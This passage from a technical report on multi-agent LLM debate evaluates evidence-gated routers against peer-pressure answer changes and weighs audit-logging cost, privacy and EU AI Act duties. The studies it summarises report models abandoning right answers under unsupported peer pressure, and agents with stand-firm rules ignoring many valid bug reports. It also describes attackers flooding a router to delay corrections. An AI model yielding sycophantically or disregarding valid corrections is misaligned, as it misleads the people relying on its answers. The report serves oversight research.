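The baseline's sharpening explains much of its confidence. Squaring the probabilities each round also squares the odds, so an agent that starts at 0.60 would reach 0.96 after three rounds without hearing from any other agent. Debates between real models show a smaller effect. Batra and colleagues found that debate produced unanimous wrong answers more often than reflection did, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma. These figures are differences between two conditions and ignore confidence, so they aren't directly comparable with the 48.8%, but they suggest the simulation is an extreme case.

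The gate's rates are zero by design, because the fallback leaves every agent with its starting answer. About half of the agents start with the wrong answer and keep it. The simulation treats the two answers the same way, so the fully connected baseline should reach a confident right consensus about as often as a confident wrong one, and the gate prevents both. When Alqithami varied the pull between 0% and 40% per round, the rate stayed at zero, so the pull affects only how confident the agents remain.

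### When evidence arrives

A gate can improve on the starting answers only if evidence reaches the agents. Alqithami ran 400 trials of a second simulation to test this, with 25 agents on a random network. The agents initially give the right answer an average probability of 0.4, so most start out wrong. Five agents start with one token of evidence each, and for eight rounds all agents forward every token they have. Each token is labeled with the answer it supports, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. A token multiplies the odds of the answer on its label by four. The gate allows this update only if enough tokens support one answer and they outnumber the tokens for the other. The table shows the percentage of agents with the right answer after the last round.

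| Method | Independent label errors | Fully correlated label errors |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 25.80 | 25.80 |
| Evidence without a gate | 91.53 | 84.00 |
| Evidence mixed with peers' opinions | 81.69 | 83.93 |
| Gate, at least one token | 91.53 | 84.00 |
| Gate, at least three tokens | 91.53 | 84.00 |
| Gate, all five tokens | 51.05 | 83.99 |

The gate with a threshold of one or three was exactly as accurate as using evidence without a gate. In 399 of the 400 trials, every agent had all five tokens by the end. With two possible labels, at least three of the five tokens always share a label, so both thresholds were met and the gate applied the same update as the ungated method. The ungated method also ignores peers' opinions, so there was no social influence for the gate to block. Both methods therefore lead the method that mixes in opinions by about ten points because they ignore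 those opinions. The method that mixes in opinions also sharpens its probabilities, so it doesn't represent every way of using opinions.

Agents took longer to reach their first right answer with the threshold of three, averaging 2.34 rounds compared with 1.57 without a gate. These averages count agents that never reached a right answer as taking eight rounds.

Requiring all five tokens to agree reduced accuracy far more. If errors are independent, all five labels are right about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). In nearly all the other cases the labels disagree, so the agents keep their starting answers, about 26% of which are right. This predicts an accuracy of 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.26, or about 50%, close to the measured 51.05%. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of four, which Alqithami didn't test, would give about 80%. When all five had to agree, 49% of agents never had the right answer, compared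 with 6% at a threshold of three.

When errors are fully correlated, a single random draw decides all five labels, so they are either all right or all wrong. Even a rule that requires unanimity then accepts the wrong ones. As with validators that share a source, a high threshold helps only to the extent that the errors are independent.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better probabilities either. When each label had a 50% chance of being wrong, the tokens carried no information. They still raised accuracy, because most agents had started out wrong and random evidence moved some of them to the right answer. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, worsened from 0.379 for the agents' initial guesses, without interaction, to 0.439 with independent errors and a threshold of three.

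### How missed evidence delays a correction

A router can also overlook valid evidence, for example because a check times out. Suppose that a token which would correct an agent is available in every round, and that the router misses it with probability $q$ each time, independently. The correction comes in round $n$ if the router misses the token $n-1$ times and then recognises it, so the average wait is

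$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,q^{\,n-1}(1-q)=\frac{1}{1-q}$$

A correction takes 1.7 rounds on average at $q=0.4$ and five at $q=0.8$. Alqithami's simulation of this case stopped after 30 rounds and counted uncorrected runs as taking 31. This cutoff lowers the expected average at $q=0.8$ only slightly, to 4.995. No wrong flips occurred during the delay, because a missed token leads to the fallback.

For a short discussion, the average is less useful than the chance that no correction comes in time. That chance is $q^n$ after $n$ rounds, so with three rounds it is 6% at $q=0.4$ and 51% at $q=0.8$. These figures assume that misses are independent, which is optimistic. A router that can't read scanned documents will miss a scanned court record in every round, so the agent will never correct its answer. If a peer sends the record only once, the router has one chance to recognise it.

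### Blocking every change on KAIROS

The KAIROS benchmark, described in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), tests a real model under peer pressure. It first shows the model a history of quiz rounds in which each peer agreed with it to some degree, then asks a new question with peer answers chosen to support or challenge the model's own answer. Alqithami analysed 3,000 questions with recorded answers from GPT-4o. None of the peers' messages contained validated evidence.

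| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 72.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After social interaction | 67.8 | 838 | 411 | 273 | 154 |
| Social interaction with reflection | 69.8 | 697 | 327 | 249 | 121 |
| The same, with the gate | 72.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gate's 72.4% accuracy also follows from its design. It had no evidence to admit, so it replaced all 697 changed answers with the original ones. It scored 2.6 points higher than reflection because it blocked 327 harmful changes and only 249 beneficial ones.

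A weaker model could have lost accuracy under the same rule. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at the start, $h$ the share of right answers that become wrong, and $g$ the share of wrong answers that become right. Blocking all changes improves accuracy if $ah>(1-a)g$, or equivalently

$$a>\frac{g}{g+h}$$

With reflection, 15% of GPT-4o's right answers became wrong and 30% of its wrong answers became right. At these rates, blocking changes improves accuracy only if more than 67% of the starting answers are right, and the starting accuracy of 72.4% isn't far above that. The rates would probably differ for another model, so designers have to measure them for their own system.

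They also depend on what the peers say. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compared unanimous peers with mixed groups. Unanimous peers increased harmful changes when they were wrong much more than they increased beneficial changes when they were right, which favours blocking. But in an experiment in *When Debate Helps* (2026), adding three short peer messages raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. A gate would ignore such messages if they came without validated evidence, and so might forgo gains like this. This is a favourable case, though, because the researchers made sure that the added messages always supported the right answer.

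### SciFact: real evidence and an unreliable validator

Alqithami's experiment on SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, is his only one that combines real model answers with real evidence. He used 200 claims, each labeled as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, first judged each claim alone. It then judged the claim again with passages from scientific abstracts, with three messages opposing its first answer, or with both. All three messages came from a single model call, and some mentioned studies without giving a source.

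The model answered again after seeing both the passages and the messages. The gate accepted this answer only if an entailment model's label for a passage agreed with it and the answer cited the document containing that passage. Otherwise the gate kept the model's first answer.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 49.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority pressure, no retrieval | 23.5 | 89 | 38 |
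| Retrieval, no pressure | 61.5 | 20 | 45 |
| Retrieval and majority pressure | 33.5 | 70 | 39 |
| The same, accepted if it cites any retrieved document | 33.5 | 69 | 38 |
| Entailment model's label, otherwise first answer | 50.0 | 26 | 28 |
| Full gate | 53.0 | 12 | 20 |
| Full gate, but falling back to the answer given under pressure | 29.5 | 81 | 42 |

The gate's gain of 4 points over the model alone is inconclusive, since the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 9.5. The gate did much better than retrieval under pressure, but the model did best when it read the passages without the peers' messages. If a system can collect an answer based on the evidence before delivering those messages, doing so may help more than a gate.

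Merely requiring a citation had no benefit. That rule accepted 196 of the 200 answers given under pressure, and 132 of them were wrong.

The full gate accepted 51 answers, 36 of which differed from the first answer. Of these 36 changes, 20 corrected an error, 12 introduced one and four replaced one wrong answer with another. The weak point was the validator (the entailment model with its threshold), which labelled 108 claims and was right on only half of them. Alqithami had aimed for 80% precision, but none of the 45 settings he tried on training claims reached it. Requiring the model's answer to agree with the label filtered out some errors, so 31 of the 51 accepted answers were right.

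The gate also couldn't change an answer to "not enough information", which was the right answer for 77 of the 200 claims. The validator gives no label when it finds neither support nor contradiction, so the gate has nothing to accept. A news-checking system would have the same problem if it needed to change a verdict from "false" to "unproven" after finding that the evidence is weak.

The last row of the table shows how much accuracy depends on the fallback. Both versions of the gate accepted the same 51 answers, so their results differ only on the other 149 claims. The version that kept the first answer was right on 75 of these, while the version that fell back to the answer given under pressure was right on 28. When evidence is often missing, designers should test the fallback as carefully as the triggers.

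The experiment also tested whether peers could do harm by influencing the search queries. The majority's messages changed all 200 queries, but the gate's accuracy fell only from 53.0% to 52.0%. Searches with and without this influence were about equally likely to find a relevant document. A peer that deliberately tried to hide evidence might do more damage.

### Related tests by other researchers

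No independent 2026 study appears to have tested a router that requires validated evidence whenever an agent changes its answer. The closest studies test instructions to the model or checks elsewhere in the system.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) studied how single Gemini agents respond to criticism from a simulated user. In one condition, agents were told to stand firm unless they received new evidence. On multiple-choice questions, this almost eliminated cases where mistaken criticism made an agent abandon a right answer. But when Gemini 3.5 Flash agents were partway through coding work, those given stand-firm rules left the code unchanged after 54–70% of valid bug reports. The agents had to decide whether a complaint counted as new evidence, whereas a router with fixed rules would make that decision for them.

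Bui's method has the agent record its main claims, its evidence and its confidence before it reads the criticism. He tested it with five models on 20 reports and calculations, in 75 trials with mistaken criticism and 25 with valid criticism.

| Method | Right work spoiled after mistaken criticism | Errors fixed after valid criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
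| Record written before the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

This is encouraging for systems that store a belief state before delivering messages, though Bui's agents also received rules for using the record. The method also has limits. When smaller models started from a wrong financial calculation and then received a helpful hint, keeping their first answer lowered accuracy.

Instructions to be more independent can suppress good changes along with bad ones, as the Reflection prompt did in Hussain and Nielbo's tests. Hao and colleagues predicted which GPT-4o agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and prompted the top fifth to be more independent. In this group, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points, but beneficial ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy didn't detectably change. In another test, they used the known answers to prompt only agents that were right and at high risk of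 adopting a peer's answer, and accuracy rose by 14.6 points. A deployed system doesn't have the known answers, so this gain only indicates how valuable a reliable check could be.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It presents evidence that a model uses some of the same internal components to yield to unsupported pressure and to update on real evidence, so suppressing one behavior can damage the other. A router avoids this damage because it leaves the model unchanged, but it can still block a good update if its evidence check fails.

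Other researchers have put checks on the group's final answer. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) trains a classifier to decide when a minority answer should replace the majority's. It measures flip precision, which is correct flips as a share of correct and wrong flips combined. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites a precision of 81.2% for a cautious classifier of this kind. A language model that made the decision after reading the whole debate had a precision of 42.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 1.37 points. Alqithami's gate made 20 beneficial and 12 harmful changes on SciFact, or 63% by a similar calculation, but the tasks differ too much to rank the methods. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) proposes a stricter check, which rejects a debate's final summary if the evidence supports less than a set share of its sentences, such as 95%. This could catch unsupported claims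 in the summary but wouldn't stop agents from changing their answers earlier in the debate.

### Choosing how strict to be

A strict evidence requirement makes sense when the first answers are usually right and a wrong change would be harmful, but it depends on an accurate validator. Designers should measure the validator's precision on their own kind of claims before they let it block changes. Precision of 50%, as on SciFact, is too low for that.

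A weak validator can still be useful as an adviser. *EviSearch* (2026) compared giving a verifier a veto with using it as an adviser in a system that extracts data from clinical trials. When the verifier had to agree before the system admitted a value, 53% of the values dropped after a negative reading were correct. When its readings only informed another agent, and the system marked unconfirmed values for review, its readings led to corrections in 0.38% of all table cells, compared with 0.26% under the veto. A news-checking system could hold a disputed change for an editor instead of rejecting it.

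Social-only disagreement could also trigger a new search without changing the answer. The agent would keep "true" while the router looked for evidence on both sides. This might recover some of the 249 beneficial changes that the gate blocked on KAIROS, but it is untested and would need a search policy fixed in advance.

Designers can estimate a gate's effect before enforcing it by having the router record the changes it would block while agents continue to change their answers freely. Once people have established the right answers for a sample of cases, designers can count how many of the recorded changes in those cases were harmful and how many were beneficial. An enforced gate would also change what agents say in later rounds, so designers should then compare complete runs with and without it.

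## How much to record: completeness against cost

Requiring evidence also takes computing time and storage, and it reduces privacy. Designers can limit these effects by checking or keeping less, but most such reductions leave auditors unable to answer some question about a change in an agent's top conclusion.

### What one audited step costs

Alqithami breaks down the cost of one step, for one agent in one round, as

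$$C_{\text{step}}=C_{\text{parse}}+C_{\text{validate}}+C_{\text{witness}}+C_{\text{priority}}+C_{\text{update}}+C_{\text{log}}$$

| Part | What the router does | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Reads the messages and extracts evidence tokens | Number and length of messages, including repeats |
| Validation | Checks signatures, dates and context, and labels passages | Number of tokens and, for labels, of candidate answers |
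| Witness | Finds tokens that satisfy a trigger | Number of tokens, steeply if a trigger needs several at once |
| Priority | Checks the trigger against the whole event and rules out higher-priority triggers | Number of tokens and triggers |
| Update | Computes the new scores | Number of candidate answers |
| Logging | Writes the record | How much the designers decide to keep |

Doubling the number of rounds doubles the total. Doubling the number of agents can increase it much more, because in a fully connected group every agent receives messages from every other. Twenty agents make 380 deliveries per round, and 40 agents make 1,560. If the new agents also bring their own evidence and all agents forward everything, each delivery doubles in size, so the router must parse about eight times as much.

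Caching removes much of the repeated work. Once the router has verified the signature on a budget page, it can reuse the result when a peer forwards the same page. Alqithami requires the cache to account for the context, the current time, the validator's version and any withdrawn keys, so the router must still recheck the page's age every round. Caching saves the most work on labelling. Suppose 20 agents each receive the same 50 passages in 10 rounds, and an entailment model compares every passage with two candidate answers. Labelling the passages again for each agent and round takes 20,000 model runs. Caching the labels reduces that to 100.

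### How many tokens the router has to check

Agents can send a router far more evidence than it needs, either by accident or to slow it down. Alqithami models a round in which $N$ tokens arrive and exactly one of them is relevant to the highest-priority trigger. Checking all the tokens takes $N$ checks. If the router stops when it finds the relevant one, which is equally likely to be in any position, the average is

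$$\frac{1+2+\dots+N}{N}=\frac{N+1}{2}$$

For 50 tokens, that is an average of 25.5 checks instead of 50. But an attacker who controls the order can put the relevant token last, so the router needs all 50 checks. Shuffling the tokens before checking them would restore the average, but the router would have to log the random seed so the checks can be replayed. The attacker could still increase the number of checks by adding more tokens.

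Alqithami counts verifying a signature and running an entailment model as one check each, and doesn't measure how long either takes. If verifying a signature took 0.1 milliseconds and running the model took 50 milliseconds, then 50 signature checks would take 5 milliseconds and 50 entailment checks would take 2.5 seconds.

A router can safely stop checking tokens early only when it has found the highest-priority trigger. In round 4 of the library log, a router that stopped at the newspaper article would have missed the council's accounts, which had priority. Stopping early also saves no checks in a round without relevant evidence, because the router has to check every token to establish that there is none. When the router does stop early, it should list the tokens it left unchecked so that an auditor can tell what else the agent received.

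A validation budget limits the checks in each round. If the budget runs out before the router has determined which trigger applies, Alqithami recommends logging a fallback or deferring the decision. The router must not apply a lower-priority trigger just because it has not confirmed a higher-priority one in time.

An attacker can exploit this limit to delay a correction. Suppose the budget is 20 checks per round, and the same 50 tokens arrive each round in a new random order. One of them would correct the agent. The router finds that token in 40% of rounds, so a correction takes 2.5 rounds on average. If an attacker adds 950 irrelevant tokens, the router finds it in only 2% of rounds, and the chance of a correction within ten rounds is 18%. Giving each sender its own share of the budget would limit the damage one agent can do. The log also has to record that the budget ran out, because otherwise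 a round full of unread evidence looks like a social-only round.

### What each storage saving gives up

The size of a log depends mostly on how often it repeats the same content. Suppose 20 agents already hold the same 50 tokens of 2 KB each, and every agent sends all of them to every other agent in each of 10 rounds. That makes 20 × 19 × 50 × 10 = 190,000 token deliveries. The log can save one copy of each token, which takes 100 KB in total, and record each delivery as a reference to that copy, here a 32-byte hash, instead of copying the token again.

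| What the log keeps | Size | What an auditor can no longer find out |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy for each delivery | 380 MB | Nothing about these deliveries |
| A reference for each delivery | 6.08 MB, plus 100 KB of content | What a token contained, if the operator loses the saved copy |
| A reference for each token, agent and round | 0.32 MB, plus 100 KB of content | Also which peers sent the token |

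Replacing copies with references is an easy choice if the operator backs up the content. Dropping the senders is more serious. The log still records that an agent had the budget page in round 3, which is enough to replay a contract that ignores senders. But the auditor can't tell whether one peer or all 19 sent the page, or test whether it would have arrived without a particular peer. Keeping only the witness for each step could reduce the references to 6.4 KB, at one token per step, but the auditor could no longer check priority or, under many contracts, replay the updates.

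Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured what an investigator loses when a log omits certain fields. Their recorder sits in the software around an agent and writes an entry whenever information moves, for example from a web page into the prompt or from the prompt into memory. They planted faults in 120 runs and tried to trace each one to the step where it began. One fault was a user's instruction that disappeared when the system summarised a long conversation, and another was an approval that the agent reused after the system restored an earlier state.

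| What the log contained | Faults traced to the right step (%) |
|---|---|
| All fields | 98.3 |
| No record of what summaries changed | 83.3 |
| No approvals or links to saved system states | 65.0 |
| No links between inputs and outputs | 48.3 |
| Tool calls only | 16.7 |
| Standard monitoring records | 10.8 |

The researchers chose both the fields and the faults, with 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault. Removing the links between inputs and outputs caused a drop of 50 percentage points, or 60 runs, equal to the total for three kinds of fault. The size of each drop is therefore a poor guide to how often such faults occur in practice. Still, the experiment supports keeping the links even when the content is too large to store with every entry. In a belief log, these links connect a passage to its label, the label to the update, and the update to the new score.

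### Sampling steps, runs or flips

Large computer systems often keep only a sample of their records. This works for estimating an average, but explaining why an agent changed its top conclusion may require records of several particular steps. If three steps led to the change and the system keeps each one independently with probability 0.5, all three survive only 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the time. To keep all three in 95% of cases, the system would have to keep about 98% of all steps and could discard only about 2%.

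Sampling whole runs is better than sampling individual steps, because keeping half of the runs takes about as much storage as keeping half of the steps but preserves the full record behind half of the changes in agents' top conclusions. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025), a study of software made up of many connected services, distinguishes head-based sampling, which selects runs before their outcome is known, from tail-based sampling, which selects them after they end. *Gleaner* (2026), which concerns the same kind of software, explains that random head-based sampling mostly keeps ordinary runs and tends to discard the rare failures that engineers need.

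The system can wait until a run ends and keep full detail only if an agent changed its top conclusion. If 5% of runs contain such a change, this takes about 5% of the storage needed to keep full detail for every run, and it preserves the record behind every change.

The system has to buffer earlier rounds because it can't predict in round 1 that an agent will flip in round 3. In the three-document case, a system that started detailed recording at the flip would keep only the minutes, and keeping one earlier round as well would still not save the budget page. The buffer should therefore hold the whole run, including social-only rounds, which can also help cause a flip. If the system stores references for each delivery, the run in the storage example needs only about 6 MB, plus its messages and prompts.

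Some details are still needed after the run ends. If an agent saves a conclusion in memory and uses it in another case a month later, the auditor needs to know where the conclusion came from. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping the parts of a session that contributed to a memory for as long as that memory exists.

If the system keeps detailed records only of runs with flips, an attacker may avoid leaving one by preventing a flip, for example by withholding the budget page or flooding the router until its budget runs out. The system should also keep runs with rejected updates or exhausted budgets, and a random sample of the rest. The sample lets an auditor compare cases where agents flipped with similar ones where they didn't.

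Related records also have to be retained together. *UniSage* (2025) describes how monitoring tools that reduce different kinds of records separately can lose the connections between them, so an operator may see where a problem appeared but not why. Connections would also be lost if one program deleted old passages while another kept the certificates that cite them.

A log can remain tamper-evident after some of its details are deleted. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep a small record of every event, with a hash of its content, and store the content elsewhere. They apply the hash chain and Merkle tree only to the small records. An operator can therefore delete the content of an uneventful round and still prove that the round took place, though nobody can then check what happened in it.

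### Measured overheads

Recording an event takes far less time than most language-model calls. The table gives median times for three systems. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second.

| System | Workload | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues, plain log | 10,000 synthetic tool calls | 20.3 µs per event | 272 bytes per event |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues, sealed log | The same calls | 47.6 µs per event | 512 bytes per event |
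| Shah and Kathrotia | 20,000 recorder calls of eight types | 12.5–81.6 µs per call, depending on type | 524 bytes per record on average |
| *CascadeLedger* (2026) | Requests with 4.31 events on average | 240 µs per request | 1,168 bytes per request |

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran their test in Python on a computer with an Apple M-series chip and 16 GB of memory. *CascadeLedger* audits systems that can pass a request from one language model to another, and its storage figure excludes text already in a cache. Dividing by the number of events gives roughly 56 µs and 271 bytes per event. The workloads differ too much to rank the systems, but their times are all in the same range. At 48 µs each, the 200 steps in the storage example would add about a hundredth of a second.

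The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues signs a batch after every 100 events, and recording an event at that point can take about 30 milliseconds, longer than the median. They suggest sending the signed batch in the background. Using measured computation but assumed prices, they also estimated the cost of publishing one hash per batch. For 100,000 events, the estimate was $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network that runs on top of it. At one event per second, an attacker who broke in could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of records. Batches of ten events would reduce this to 10 seconds and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network.

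Ojewale and colleagues call the overhead of their Python library modest, but they report no measurements of time, storage or tokens. They warn that a long-running system can produce millions of records, so auditors need tools that summarise the log and pick out anomalies.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run produces between tens and a few hundred monitoring records, with 64 in one example. At 524 bytes each, those 64 would take about 34 KB. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand records take half a megabyte, so a million runs of a thousand records each would produce half a terabyte per day if they all ran daily. Archiving screenshots for a thousand records takes much more space, hundreds of megabytes or more.

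These figures exclude the extra text that language models have to process, which could cost more than the logging. A 2 KB passage is roughly 500 tokens, the small units of text that models read. If a language model labels the passages in the caching example, it would process about 50,000 tokens over 100 calls, or about 10 million over 20,000 calls. Fixed checks, such as comparing dates or hashes, add no tokens. In the test by Shah and Kathrotia, fixed checks alone detected 91.7% of the planted faults, and adding a model raised this to 98.3%. It therefore makes sense to run fixed checks on everything and use a model only where text has to be interpreted.

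Replaying a log can take longer than writing it, but the replay can wait until the agents have finished. In *CascadeLedger*, the most thorough replay took a median of 4.68 milliseconds per trace, or 1.63 milliseconds on a sample.

An operator may also need to prove that a provider ran the model it advertised. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes saving some of the numbers the model uses to choose each token, and estimates that this takes about 1 KB per token. At that rate, 200 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 100 MB, far more than the belief log. The provider can delete the data after a set period if nobody requests an audit.

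### What the law and current standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its release and overseeing its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the system.

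These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

None of the three articles mentions belief states or an agent's intermediate conclusions. If an agent's switch from "suitable" to "unsuitable" decides whether a job applicant gets an interview, a regulator could reasonably treat the switch as a relevant event. But the Act doesn't explicitly classify it as one, and it doesn't require a certificate linking the switch to evidence. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering either. Article 12 probably doesn't apply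 to the system in the opening case, because news checking is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Technical standards cover parts of a belief log. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, has generative AI conventions for recording times, components and tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia found that these leave out how much the system trusts a source, what a summary dropped and where a memory came from. Wang and colleagues also consider PROV and OpenLineage, a standard for tracking data through processing steps, and conclude that agents still lack a unified format. A designer can use OpenTelemetry for the steps and PROV for the links between them, but has to add custom fields for belief states, certificates and fallbacks. The designer should publish the definitions of these fields so that outsiders can read the log.

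### The privacy cost of keeping everything

A complete record can contain confidential documents, passwords, personal data and private conversations. Even the search queries may be sensitive, for example if they name someone the system is checking for fraud. Wang and colleagues warn that such records can become a security and compliance risk.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing descriptive data instead of raw text where possible, and limiting access to the detailed logs. They also want the system to record who reads the logs, so that the audit trail doesn't become a way to watch workers or users unnoticed.

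Hashing gives limited protection, because anyone can hash a list of likely names or answers and compare the results with the log. For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. This stops outsiders from testing guesses, but an auditor then needs the key, or help from someone who holds it, to verify a match.

Encryption lets an operator reveal only part of the record. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. Deletion is harder because the system derives the event keys from a key for the whole batch, and the operator can use that key to recompute a deleted event key. To prevent this, the operator has to destroy or replace the batch's key material, which may affect other events. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that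 this satisfies EU data protection law.

Deleting private content can also remove what an auditor needs. Wang and colleagues suggest that an operator could commit only to the structure of a record, meaning its entries, their links and their order. An outsider could then detect a missing or reordered entry without seeing any private text. But an auditor couldn't check whether the budget page contradicted the claim without the page itself, so the operator has to keep it, perhaps encrypted, until the period for challenging the verdict has passed.

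### Choosing a recording level

The replay record below is a sensible default for most systems whose verdicts matter. The system can buffer the investigation record during each run, then keep it for runs with flips, rejected updates or exhausted budgets, and for a random sample of other runs. The sizes are for the storage example and assume a 512-byte record for each of the 200 steps.

| Level | What it keeps | What it can prove, if the log is sound | When it suffices | Size |
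|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip record | Scores before and after each step, certificates and hashes of the witnesses | When each flip happened and which evidence the router named | Low-stakes monitoring, where nobody needs to check the evidence again | About 0.1 MB |
| Replay record | Also all validated tokens with labels, their content, rule versions, times and router decisions | That the router applied the contract correctly, and which recorded tokens its updates depended on | Published verdicts and internal reviews | About 0.5 MB |
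| Investigation record | Also senders, messages, prompts, searches, model outputs and an independent second record | Who sent the evidence and where the two records disagree; it also permits reruns that test what influenced the model | Disputed decisions, suspected manipulation and serious harm | At least 6.3 MB, plus messages, prompts and the second record |
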